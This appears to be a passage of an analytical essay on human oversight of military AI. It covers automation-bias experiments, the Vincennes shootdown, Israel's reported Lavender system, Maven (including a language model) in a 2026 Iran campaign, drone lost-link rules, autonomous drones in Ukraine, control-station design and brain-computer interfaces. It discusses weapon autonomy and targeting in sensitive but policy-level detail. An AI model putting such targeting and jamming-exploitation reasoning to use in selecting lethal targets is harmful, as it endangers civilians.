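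Better software doesn't necessarily reduce the number of wrongful attacks. Suppose the software makes 100 errors and a human reviewer catches 80 percent of them, so 20 get through. If engineers halve the errors to 50, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 30 percent, 35 get through. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of earlier experiments that gives some reason to expect reviewers to relax. It found that people made more automation-bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

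A second reviewer helps most when working independently of the first. If each catches 80 percent of the errors, only 4 out of 100 get through. But a second reviewer who sees the same image and knows that a colleague has approved it might catch only 30 percent of the 20 errors the first one missed, which leaves 14.

Careful review also takes time. Reviewing 1,000 targets takes one person more than 33 hours at two minutes each, but less than six hours at 20 seconds each. A commander who wants them all reviewed by tomorrow needs either more reviewers or shorter reviews, and shorter reviews are easier to arrange.

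### Experiments with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is probably the largest military-themed experiment of this kind. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person made ten identifications, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After each one, they usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether its advice was right.

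The chance that a person switched answers after AI advice was about 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. They think complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experienced people use it sensibly.

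The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than the sample size suggests. The curve counts every switch, including those that corrected a mistake. Participants also averaged only 53 percent correct in the practice rounds, where guessing would have scored 50 percent, and someone who is close to guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested system. The top end of the curve probably relies on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A separate result supports the interpretation better. Among people who did badly in practice, those with more AI background were more likely to switch in the right direction, with accuracy rising from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

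In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent) and the civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9 percent). These totals include trials in which the AI was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the researchers estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

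At those rates, the cadets would approve about 8 of the 100 wrong proposals above, and the civilians about 18. But the participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which a reviewer working through a queue of proposals usually doesn't do.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. These figures are probably too high. Each person had five easier rounds and got AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, so 236 cadets should have had about 520 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind. The published total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which there was nothing to reject because the AI's advice matched the cadet's earlier answer.

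Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent), while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. This is encouraging, since the cadets were paying attention to the evidence they had about reliability. But in this experiment the evidence was worthless, because the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. An army that exaggerates how well it has tested a system could mislead its most attentive officers in the same way.

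Both experiments are weak evidence about combat. The participants weren't frightened or exhausted, no superior was demanding more targets, and their mistakes killed no one. They worked alone for a few minutes on a question with a clear answer, whereas an analyst may use the same software for months and has to weigh civilian lives. The experiments also didn't measure errors of omission, the kind that sorting software is most likely to cause. They show that some people abandon a right answer because a machine disagrees, even without the pressures of combat, but they can't show how often this happens in war.

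### The USS Vincennes

People can make a bad decision with good data if they misread it. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and collected accurate data.

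The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the captain, who was already fighting Iranian gunboats, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Two mistakes made the airliner look like a fighter. First, a crew member checked the aircraft's identification signal and received a military code, possibly from a different aircraft. The device was still picking up signals from around the airfield because an operator had to move its search range by hand as the airliner flew away. Second, another crew member reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although it was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

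The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the investigation, doubted that the altitude report was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings. He put most of the blame on Iran and cleared the crew, so his view may be generous to them. But he recommended studying a display that would mark each aircraft as ascending or descending, and he wanted a senior officer to confirm reports of that importance. The crew had to work out the trend by comparing numbers while the ship was turning hard and firing, so an arrow showing the trend would have helped them more than extra data.

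Kahn and colleagues call the case algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The 1988 report contradicts this and says Aegis was never advertised as able to identify types of aircraft, which was left to human judgment. If so, the crew had no correct identification to reject, and trusting the machine more wouldn't have saved the airliner unless someone had also read the altitude properly.

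### Lavender

In Gaza, the dispute is over whether analysts did any real checking. Six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender in *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the Israeli outlet Local Call. By their account, engineers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then looked for similar features among Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets contained 37,000 people.

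About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that 90 percent belonged to people affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the list, according to the officers. One of them said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. He also said the most common mistake, which this check could not detect, happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

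A 10 percent error rate across all 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 were wrong. The real number could be higher, because the officers said they lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. In a hypothetical case, the original threshold marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and a lower one adds another 1,000, 300 of them wrongly. The overall error rate doubles to 20 percent, so the sample used to justify the system no longer reflects its accuracy.

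The officers also said that the army had allowed a fixed number of civilian deaths for each junior militant targeted, at times 15 or 20. With a fixed allowance, an officer looks up a number instead of judging whether an attack is proportionate. The magazine reported that software miscounted the civilians in targeted homes.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the *Guardian* that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the "system" is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it assesses civilian harm separately for each strike. Both accounts could be partly true, since the practice the officers described may have departed from the directives.

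*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully verify such claims without access to the systems. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think the story about reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Even if they are right, much of the responsibility lies with whoever set the threshold. An analyst who faithfully applies a threshold that is too low will approve many wrong targets without showing any automation bias.

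### The campaign against Iran

The United States used decision aids on a larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the system combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence about enemy troops, helps find targets, weighs the available weapons and presents a commander with options. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* quotes a US Central Command spokesman as saying that AI helps soldiers make "smarter decisions faster".

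The figures are evidence of speed but not of accuracy. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many of them were probably airfields and other fixed sites that analysts could have checked weeks earlier. The time available for each target also depends on how many people share the work. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that twenty people using Maven before the war could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If twenty people split 1,000 proposals equally over a 12-hour shift and did nothing else, each would have about 14 minutes per target. That might be enough to check an airfield whose location hasn't changed in years, but not to find out who now uses a former barracks.

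A strike on a school in the town of Minab shows the kind of error such a check has to catch. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American reporting, says a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that an American cruise missile had probably hit the school. The strike killed more than 165 people, mostly girls aged 7 to 12. People familiar with the findings said the coordinates came from outdated military intelligence. Satellite images showed that the building had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017.

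That account doesn't establish whether software proposed the school as a target, so the strike isn't a proven case of automation bias. But it shows why a reviewer needs a source separate from the database behind the proposal. Someone who checks a proposal against the same outdated database will agree with it, however long they take. A display that put the date of the coordinates next to a recent image would have given the reviewer a reason to stop.

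Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using it may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. When commanders judge a system by how many targets it produces, the people who check them start to look like an obstacle. In a book quoted by +972 Magazine, the head of an Israeli intelligence unit had already described human staff as a "bottleneck".

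Supporters hope that better information will reduce civilian deaths. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked at early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence of a reduction. Civilian harm rose when the Americans introduced the software. The timing doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed, but it does mean that those who claim a benefit need to provide evidence for it.

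### Plans drafted by language models

Maven also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, so that users could ask the system questions in ordinary English. The *Washington Post* reported that the model helped identify targets and rank them by importance, according to India TV's *How US military used AI to attack Iran*. An agent built on such a model can also carry out a series of steps on its own. If asked how to stop rocket fire from a valley, for example, it might search intelligence reports, choose twelve targets, assign an aircraft to each, estimate the civilian harm and write up three options for the commander.

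Reviewing such a plan is harder than checking one proposed target, because a mistake in any step can spoil the result. If the plan depends on twelve steps, each with an independent 98 percent chance of being right, the chance that all twelve are right is only about 78 percent. The mistakes can also be hard to see. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now often look plausible, and Horowitz and Kahn give the example of a language model that attributes a nonexistent article to a real author. In a military plan, the equivalent might be a claim that civilians left a compound in March, with a citation to a report that doesn't support it.

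A well-written plan can also narrow the commander's choice. If all three of its options involve an attack, the commander may compare them carefully and never consider waiting a day. Staff can use a planning agent to widen the choice, for instance by asking it to find evidence against their own plan. Engineers can also make the agent link every factual claim to the original report so that a reviewer can check it.

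A commander can't use the aircraft experiments to estimate how often staff would miss errors in such plans. Participants chose between two answers and, in the easier rounds, could compare the advice with a picture. A reviewer with a long plan has no such picture, and checking every step might take as long as writing the plan by hand. Staff under pressure will probably check some steps and trust the rest, so the agent should mark the claims that the decision to attack depends on.

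### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training has the most direct support, because the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the civilians. But the comparison can't show that training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, the cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, and they were better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52 percent. A clear gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but that adjustment can't remove every difference between people who chose a military career and people who didn't.

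It's also unclear what the training should contain. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve is right, a short introduction to AI could make operators trust it more without making them more careful. In the 2026 comparison, however, AI background didn't predict who followed wrong advice. Training could also teach operators to do the task without help. In the larger survey, people with a perfect practice score switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, while those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time. But practice scores didn't predict errors in the 2026 comparison either. The best way to find out what works would be to assign soldiers at random to different courses and then test them on the same task.

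A second remedy is to make operators record their own judgment before they see the software's. Both experiments required this of every participant, so neither can show how much it helps. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since some participants still gave up a correct answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which concluded that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. To do that, operators need information to check it against. In the harder rounds of the aircraft task, the picture completely hid one of the identifying features, and participants could not always tell whether the advice was right.

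Forced judgment also limits how much an aid can narrow down what a person has to review. An analyst can judge one vehicle before seeing the software's score, but can't judge ten hours of video before the software sorts it. A military could require a separate judgment for the riskiest proposed targets, such as people and buildings, and for a random sample of the others.

The evidence that explanations help people use opaque software well is mixed. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A minimal explanation such as "Matches known launcher, 94 percent" gives the operator nothing to check. "The launch rail is hidden, and the match relies on the wheels" is more useful because the operator can look for the rail.

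Slower displays would hold back the approve button for a set time, or until the operator has opened the evidence. Neither experiment tested this. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time. A delay could help an analyst reviewing a building that will still be there tomorrow. On the Vincennes, the captain had no time for a delay and needed a display that was quicker to read.

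All four remedies are meant to change how the operator behaves, but the organisation may be causing the over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault. One of the Lavender officers recalled superiors shouting at his unit to bring them more targets. To spend ten minutes checking a doubtful name, an analyst under that pressure needs a commander who will accept a shorter list.

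## Human-machine connectivity: data links, control stations and brain-computer interfaces

Even with a good display and enough time to decide, an operator can't stop a weapon that doesn't receive the order. Connecting the two requires a radio or cable link and a control station for the operator. Some military forecasts also include a device that reads commands from the operator's brain. In Ukraine, where jamming often breaks radio links, both armies now use drones that can finish an attack without a link.

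### What a link has to carry

To control an attack while it is happening, an operator needs a usable picture from the weapon and a way to send commands back. An abort command takes far less data than live video, so a weak link may still carry commands after the picture has become useless. The operator can then still approve the attack without a usable picture, and the log will record that a person authorised it. If the picture gets through but commands don't, the operator can't intervene.

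| Problem | Effect on the picture | Effect on the command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | The operator sees where people were a few seconds ago | An abort may arrive after the last moment when it could help |
| Limited capacity | Video turns blurred or jerky, or shrinks to occasional stills | Short commands usually get through |
| Jamming | The screen freezes or goes blank | The weapon receives nothing and falls back on its settings |

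Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the picture takes two seconds to reach the operator, the operator needs four seconds to notice a cyclist and decide to abort, and the command takes two seconds to reach the missile. The operator can save the cyclist only if the cyclist comes into view at least eight seconds before impact. A cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second covers 40 metres in that time, so the operator would have to watch for cyclists well outside the blast area. Without the link delay, the distance would be 20 metres.

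One way to shorten the delay is to move the operator closer. Christian Enemark's *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* examines plans for armed drones that would fly beside a crewed fighter and be supervised by its pilot. Satellite signals between continents arrive a few seconds late, which leaves less time to divert a missile when a civilian walks into the target area. A short link avoids most of that delay and is harder to jam. But an operator in the fighter is in danger and must also fly the aircraft. The US Air Force has talked of up to five drones per fighter, and the head of a Boeing drone programme has acknowledged that their data could overload the pilot.

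When a data link has too little capacity, engineers have to decide what to leave out. A sharp, time-stamped still image may be more useful for judging a target than smooth but blurred video. Software on the drone could also send only the part of the image that it has classified as a rocket launcher. This saves capacity, but the operator would not see what is next to the launcher, such as a clinic.

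### Five choices when the link fails

Before launch, someone has to settle what the weapon will do if it loses contact. There are five basic choices.

| What the weapon does | Which human decision survives | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aborts the attack and lands or disables itself | The rule that nothing happens without live approval | The force loses the weapon, and the enemy can protect a target by jamming |
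| Returns to base | The same rule | The force keeps the weapon but gives up the mission |
| Waits for the link to come back | The operator's decision, until fuel or time runs out | The operator's knowledge is out of date when contact resumes |
| Continues to a target that a person has already approved | The choice of target, as things stood at the last contact | Nobody can call off the attack if civilians arrive |
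| Selects a new target | Only the limits that people set before launch | Software picks the target and nobody can correct it |

A drone that is programmed to wait also needs a rule for what to do when its fuel runs low. Two drones that each wait ten minutes behave the same way during that time, even if one then flies home and the other attacks. Anyone who asks a government about its weapons should therefore ask what they do after waiting.

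Continuing to an approved target after the link fails can be reasonable or reckless, depending on the target. An approved bridge will still be there in an hour, although the traffic on it will be different. But suppose an operator approves a rocket launcher as a target at noon, the link fails a minute later and the drone arrives at 12:06. Nobody has looked at the launcher for five minutes. If the launcher has driven off, a drone that attacks the old coordinates will hit whatever is there now. If the drone searches nearby instead, it may attack a different launcher, or a farm truck that resembles one. Software is then selecting the target, whatever the setting is called. Designers can prevent this by making the drone break off the attack when it doesn't find the approved object at the approved place.

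The enemy can exploit each rule. If jamming sends a drone home, the enemy will put jammers around everything valuable, and commanders will want a drone that keeps going. If jamming lets a drone choose its own targets, the enemy can jam it over a town. A force could sensibly let weapons continue to fixed targets that people have checked, provided that nobody is likely to be nearby, and require them to break off all other attacks, but it would have to accept that some launchers would survive.

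The rule also has to cover what happens when contact returns. An approval that the operator sent before the outage might reach the drone several minutes late, after the situation has changed, so it should expire after a short time.

Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, says in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the American directive is unclear about how much human judgment is "appropriate" where the enemy is trying to disrupt communications. He wants the Pentagon to specify when commanders may take people out of the loop. Such guidance would be most useful if it set a rule, for each type of weapon and target, on what the weapon must do when it loses its data link, because outsiders could then test whether the weapon follows it.

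### Onboard guidance in Ukraine

Older attack drones in Ukraine either fly to programmed coordinates or have a pilot who steers them by radio or through a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming can't affect a cable, but the cable's length limits how far the drone can go. Both armies have also added software that takes over near the end of an attack, keeping the drone pointed at a target the pilot has picked even if the signal drops. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of *New York Times* reporting, describes drones on both sides that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack by themselves.

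This "last mile" guidance is a mild form of continuing to an approved target, because the approval is only seconds old. The pilot cannot abort during those seconds, much as a gunner cannot call back a shell after firing it.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted Russian V2U drones found no parts that would let an operator control them, but did find enough computing power to recognise objects. The drones have reportedly selected their own targets and used visual markings to coordinate with each other. Lost-link rules don't apply to drones like these because they have no link to an operator.

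Jamming is only one reason to build such drones. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of the *New York Times* investigation into the Zaporizhzhia strike, notes that drone pilots have become prime targets. An army short of people has good reason to want drones that don't need pilots. A more reliable radio link would remove only some of the reasons to make drones autonomous.

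### The ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, *New Scientist* published a claim that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers with no person involved in selecting them. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the attack to two years before the report, and Mako places it near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024.

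Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that soldiers had sent ten quadcopters to the front in what he called "Terminator mode", to attack anything they found in an area. There was "no connection to the drone at all", he said, not even video. He said piloted drones flew over later and found that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) repeats the details.

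According to Kokhanovskyy, people deliberately launched the drones without a connection, though some accounts suggest the drones carried on after losing contact. His description makes the case evidence of what one unit was willing to launch, not of how a supervised drone behaves when an enemy jams it.

It's also weak evidence. Kokhanovskyy supplies drones and has an interest in their reputation. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and officially it doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without a person. People could use the piloted drones to count what the others had hit, but not to find out what the software had misidentified, ignored or missed, or whether a soldier had tried to surrender. One academic told *New Scientist* that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better militarily, presumably reasoning that Ukraine would otherwise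 have repeated it. That is a lot to infer from one unconfirmed mission, and the army may have had legal or political reasons not to repeat it.

Ukraine may loosen its ban on fully autonomous attacks on people. Officials at the same event said the government was discussing this with companies. Antena 3 also reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, recently dismissed as defence minister, said Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in recent months. According to him, the drones attacked fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians. His statement is stronger evidence that Ukraine is developing such weapons than Kokhanovskyy's story, because he ran the ministry, but no outside source has confirmed the results.

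### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Investigators know much more about the Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia produces in large numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The dead were a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

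Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the American newspaper's investigation, sets out why Ukrainian officials and experts think the drone was autonomous. Each piece of evidence supports a different part of the conclusion:

| What investigators reported | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No antennas, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody could steer the drones or call them off | They could have been flying a programmed route |
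| A camera and a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin | The drones could analyse images on board | They could have used the images only to navigate |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drones followed landmarks | How they chose what to hit |
| Code listing the kinds of object to attack, such as propane tanks | The software could choose an object by itself | Whether it had chosen one on this flight |

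Antena 3 concedes that a missing antenna proves little by itself, but says a drone on a programmed route wouldn't need an Nvidia chip. The stored terrain pictures weaken that argument, because a drone that navigates by landmarks needs a computer to compare images. The code is the best evidence that software was meant to select the target. Investigators could read it only because the Russians hadn't encrypted the computer.

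All of this comes from the Ukrainian side, and Russia has not confirmed it. The reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode. Nvidia confirmed what the computers were but said it doesn't sell them in Russia. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone doesn't appear in the article. Still, the Ukrainians had found similar drones before 6 July, and they evidently believe their own findings, because defenders in the city have started disguising propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

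Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, calls the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killed civilians. She may well be right, but autonomous targeting did not necessarily cause the deaths. The drone hit a wall before it reached any target, which a piloted drone can also do. The lack of a data link did matter, because nobody could turn the drone aside when people ran for shelter, though it's impossible to say whether a Russian operator would have done so. People had chosen to send the drone to a petrol station in a city, and they would have made the same choice with a working radio link.

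Some experts argue that autonomous weapons that check their targets are safer than the alternatives, since an unguided bomb or artillery shell can't check what it is about to hit. The comparison is fair when the alternative is to shell the same street. But the software has to check for the right things, because a drone that looks only for propane tanks won't detect people standing beside them.

Both cases also show that a weapon that sends back no data is hard to investigate. Mako warns that such weapons leave few operator logs or videos, which makes unlawful attacks harder to prove and easier to deny. The Ukrainians needed other drones to find out what their ten had done, and the Russians probably use reconnaissance drones and informants for the same purpose. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned as much as they did only because some drones failed to explode and the Russians had left the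 code readable. A military that wants to be accountable for weapons without data links must plan its own way to record what they attack.

### What a control station must show and allow

A good link is useless if the operator can't make sense of what it delivers. Ioana Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses three properties from robotics research to describe what an operator needs. Here they are, applied to the search for a rocket launcher:

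| Property | What the station shows or allows | What happens without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observability (the operator can monitor the weapon) | Position, fuel, current mode, and the age of the picture | The operator approves an attack from a frozen image |
| Predictability (the operator understands how it will behave) | Where it will search next, and what it will do if the link fails | The operator expects it to fly home, and it attacks |
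| Directability (the operator can influence it) | A new route, a pause or an abort, each with confirmation that it arrived | The operator presses "abort" and can't tell whether it worked |

The operator also has to understand the surroundings. Psychologists call this "situation awareness" and divide it into perceiving things, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. An operator might see a bus, realise that it is heading towards the launcher, and work out that it will be alongside when the missile lands. If the screen only marks the bus, the operator has to work out the other two steps under pressure. A line showing where the bus will be in twenty seconds would help much more.

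Display designers often cite the USS Vincennes, as does Puscas. She blames a confusing display, which is consistent with the 1988 investigation, and excessive trust in the ship's Aegis system. Kahn and colleagues blamed too little trust. Neither claim about trust fits the investigators' finding that Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft.

The 2012 text of the American directive required interfaces to be "readily understandable", to report the system's status and to give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Puscas warns against reading this as a demand for the simplest possible display. Many of the engineers who study such systems think that a simple screen hides complexity without reducing it. For instance, a green light labelled "connected" might stay on while the video falls twelve seconds behind.

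Designers do better when they start from the operator's job. In studies of reconnaissance drones, operators wanted to "fly the camera": they cared about where the camera pointed, not the aircraft's roll and pitch, so designers gave them controls that let them do that. For an armed drone, the equivalent might be a station that automates the flying but makes it easy to view the area around the target from another side.

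No display can keep a person alert through hours in which nothing happens. One expert told Puscas that command centres are often quiet until something suddenly happens, and that the situation is then hard to understand however good the interface is. Operators also get out of practice at taking over when automation is reliable. A British defence ministry paper suggests asking operators to search for particular objects or investigate anomalies, and another expert suggests messages that prompt them to check the system. Mica Endsley, who developed the three-part account of situation awareness, told Puscas that operators need meaningful tasks. This sounds right, since people soon learn to dismiss prompts that never matter.

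### Brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces are the most ambitious proposal for connecting people to weapons, and the furthest from use. An interface picks up electrical signals from the brain through a cap or an implant, and software called a decoder translates them into commands. Some interfaces also send information into the brain.

Enemark sets out the case for brain-computer interfaces before arguing against it. As drones get faster and more numerous, even a well-trained pilot with an excellent cockpit will eventually be unable to keep up. A military could then give up human control, slow the software down, or speed up the pilot. It won't want to slow its software down if the enemy's is fast. Brain signals come before hand movements, so a pilot with an interface could cancel an attack on a wrongly identified airliner a little sooner. Enemark quotes a prediction from a 2020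 study by the research organisation RAND that such interfaces might become the only way for people to keep pace with machines.

How much time brain-computer interfaces would save depends on which part of the decision they replace. Denise Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, distinguishes two kinds. With an active interface, the soldier gives a deliberate mental command. In her example, he watches video from an armed ground vehicle, finds a target and imagines pressing a button with his right hand, and the vehicle fires. With a reactive interface, the soldier watches a rapid series of images, each shown for 200 to 500 milliseconds. His brain responds to a target about 250 to 500 milliseconds after he sees it, before he is aware of recognising it. The computer detects that response and fires.

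In Trabucco's hypothetical drone example, the operator had fourteen seconds but, on the figures assumed earlier, needed fifteen, ten of them for judging. If half a second of that went on moving a hand to a button, an active interface would save it, but the operator would still need fourteen and a half seconds and be too late. A reactive interface could produce a command in about two seconds, but only by leaving out the ten seconds of judging. Neither would prevent jamming, because the command still has to travel from the computer to the drone by radio.

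### Why reactive interfaces fail the legal test

Koecke thinks an active interface is lawful, because the soldier can hesitate, look around and decide, as he could with a trigger. She considers a reactive one unlawful in itself. Her argument runs as follows:

1. The soldier has to follow the rules of distinction and proportionality.
2. To be sure of doing this, the soldier must be able to predict that the system will attack only lawful targets, and most scholars think that this takes supervision during the operation, with the power to intervene.
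3. With a reactive interface, the signal to fire is also the earliest detectable sign of the soldier's reaction, so he has no moment in which to veto it.
4. He can switch the whole system off, but can't stop a particular shot, so he lacks meaningful human control.

Koecke argues that testing soldiers beforehand could not replace the veto, because the law demands constant care during operations. Such a test would have soldiers react to thousands of images in a simulator and then review them consciously. If the two judgments nearly always agreed, the argument goes, a soldier could trust his reactions. But the obvious precaution is to let the same soldier decide consciously, and she thinks he would never do worse that way. Reactive interfaces differ in this respect from autonomous weapons, whose supporters can claim that software might outperform a person.

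She also considers the argument that war may become too fast for conscious decisions. She answers that a ban would slow both sides equally, and that an army can't use a pace it helped to create as an excuse. This is the weakest step in her argument, because it assumes that the enemy also obeys the ban. A ship's crew would still have to defend itself against missiles from an attacker that broke the law. But the crew can already use automatic missile defences, which don't rely on anyone's brain signals, so this gap may matter little in practice.

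Her conclusion applies to a reactive signal that fires a weapon, but the same signal might be useful for sorting images. In an invented example, a soldier spends about four minutes looking at 1,000 images, ten of which show lawful targets. His brain responds to nine of the ten and to 2 percent of the other images, which makes about 20 false responses. If each response fires a gun, the system carries out about 20 wrongful attacks. If each response only flags the image for review, the soldier has about 29 images to examine properly instead of 1,000. He may miss the tenth target, but he decides about each of the others.

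Enemark's objections also cover deliberate commands. If a captured pilot has an implant that can still summon a drone, the enemy might treat the pilot as a continuing threat and kill them, or cut the device out. Enemies might then mistreat any captured pilot on suspicion of having an implant. He also worries that if an interface sends the software's output straight into the brain, a pilot might stop experiencing it as outside advice and no longer see any reason to override it. This second risk is speculative, but it is an extreme form of automation bias that a better screen could not fix.

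### What has been demonstrated

The concrete achievements so far are mostly civilian. Anna Gielas, writing on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, reports that in 2024 Neuralink implanted devices in people that let them control digital systems by thought. Synchron, whose device reaches the brain through blood vessels, has connected it to ChatGPT and Apple's headset. Koecke mentions a paralysed man who drove a Formula One car using his thoughts. Someone steering a car or moving a cursor can see an error and correct it at once, which isn't possible after firing a shot.

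Gielas's article claims in its introduction that the United States and China are already field-testing brain-computer interfaces, but it describes no test in which anyone used one to select or attack a target. Koecke cites a projection that collaborations of this kind will dominate military systems by the early 2030s, while a 2019 US Army report predicted implants for controlling drones by 2050 or sooner. Electrode caps are easier to accept than surgical implants, but the skull weakens the signals they pick up.

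Gielas raises a further problem, which also affects active interfaces, that decoders have to interpret ambiguous signals. After a wrongful killing, investigators might be unable to tell whether the soldier meant to fire, the device malfunctioned or the decoder misread a stray thought. Recording the soldier's brain activity could help to settle this, but would seriously intrude on the soldier's privacy. A simple safeguard would be to require a separate physical action before the weapon fires, although this would take up the half second that the interface had saved.

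She sees more promise in devices that only monitor the brain. They could detect that one soldier is overloaded and pass a decision to another who is calmer. The designers of the Tempest, a fighter that Britain is developing with Italy and Japan, reportedly plan to put sensors in the pilot's helmet for a similar purpose, but software rather than another person could take over. That might save an unconscious pilot's life, but to keep a human in control, the software would have to take over only the flying and not the decision to attack.

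Gielas lists several options for regulation, including a ban on using brain-computer interfaces to control weapons directly, which would leave medical uses alone. Governments have a precedent in the 1995 protocol that banned lasers designed to blind people without banning military lasers in general. They might reasonably make an exception for stopping an attack, because a decoder that aborts by mistake lets a target such as a rocket launcher escape, while one that fires by mistake may kill someone. The order to abort could come from the rapid signal the brain produces when a person sees a machine make a mistake, which researchers have used in early experiments to correct robots.

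## Machine-to-machine autonomy: people set the limits and machines carry out the engagement

Some attacks leave no time for human judgment, even with a brain-computer interface that might save the operator half a second. Under machine-to-machine autonomy, people instead choose the system's mode, set its limits and decide when to activate it. The machines then exchange data, divide up the targets and fire without anyone approving each shot. Supporters still count this as human control because people can make the earlier choices carefully, with maps, legal advice and time to think.

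### How an automated air defence works

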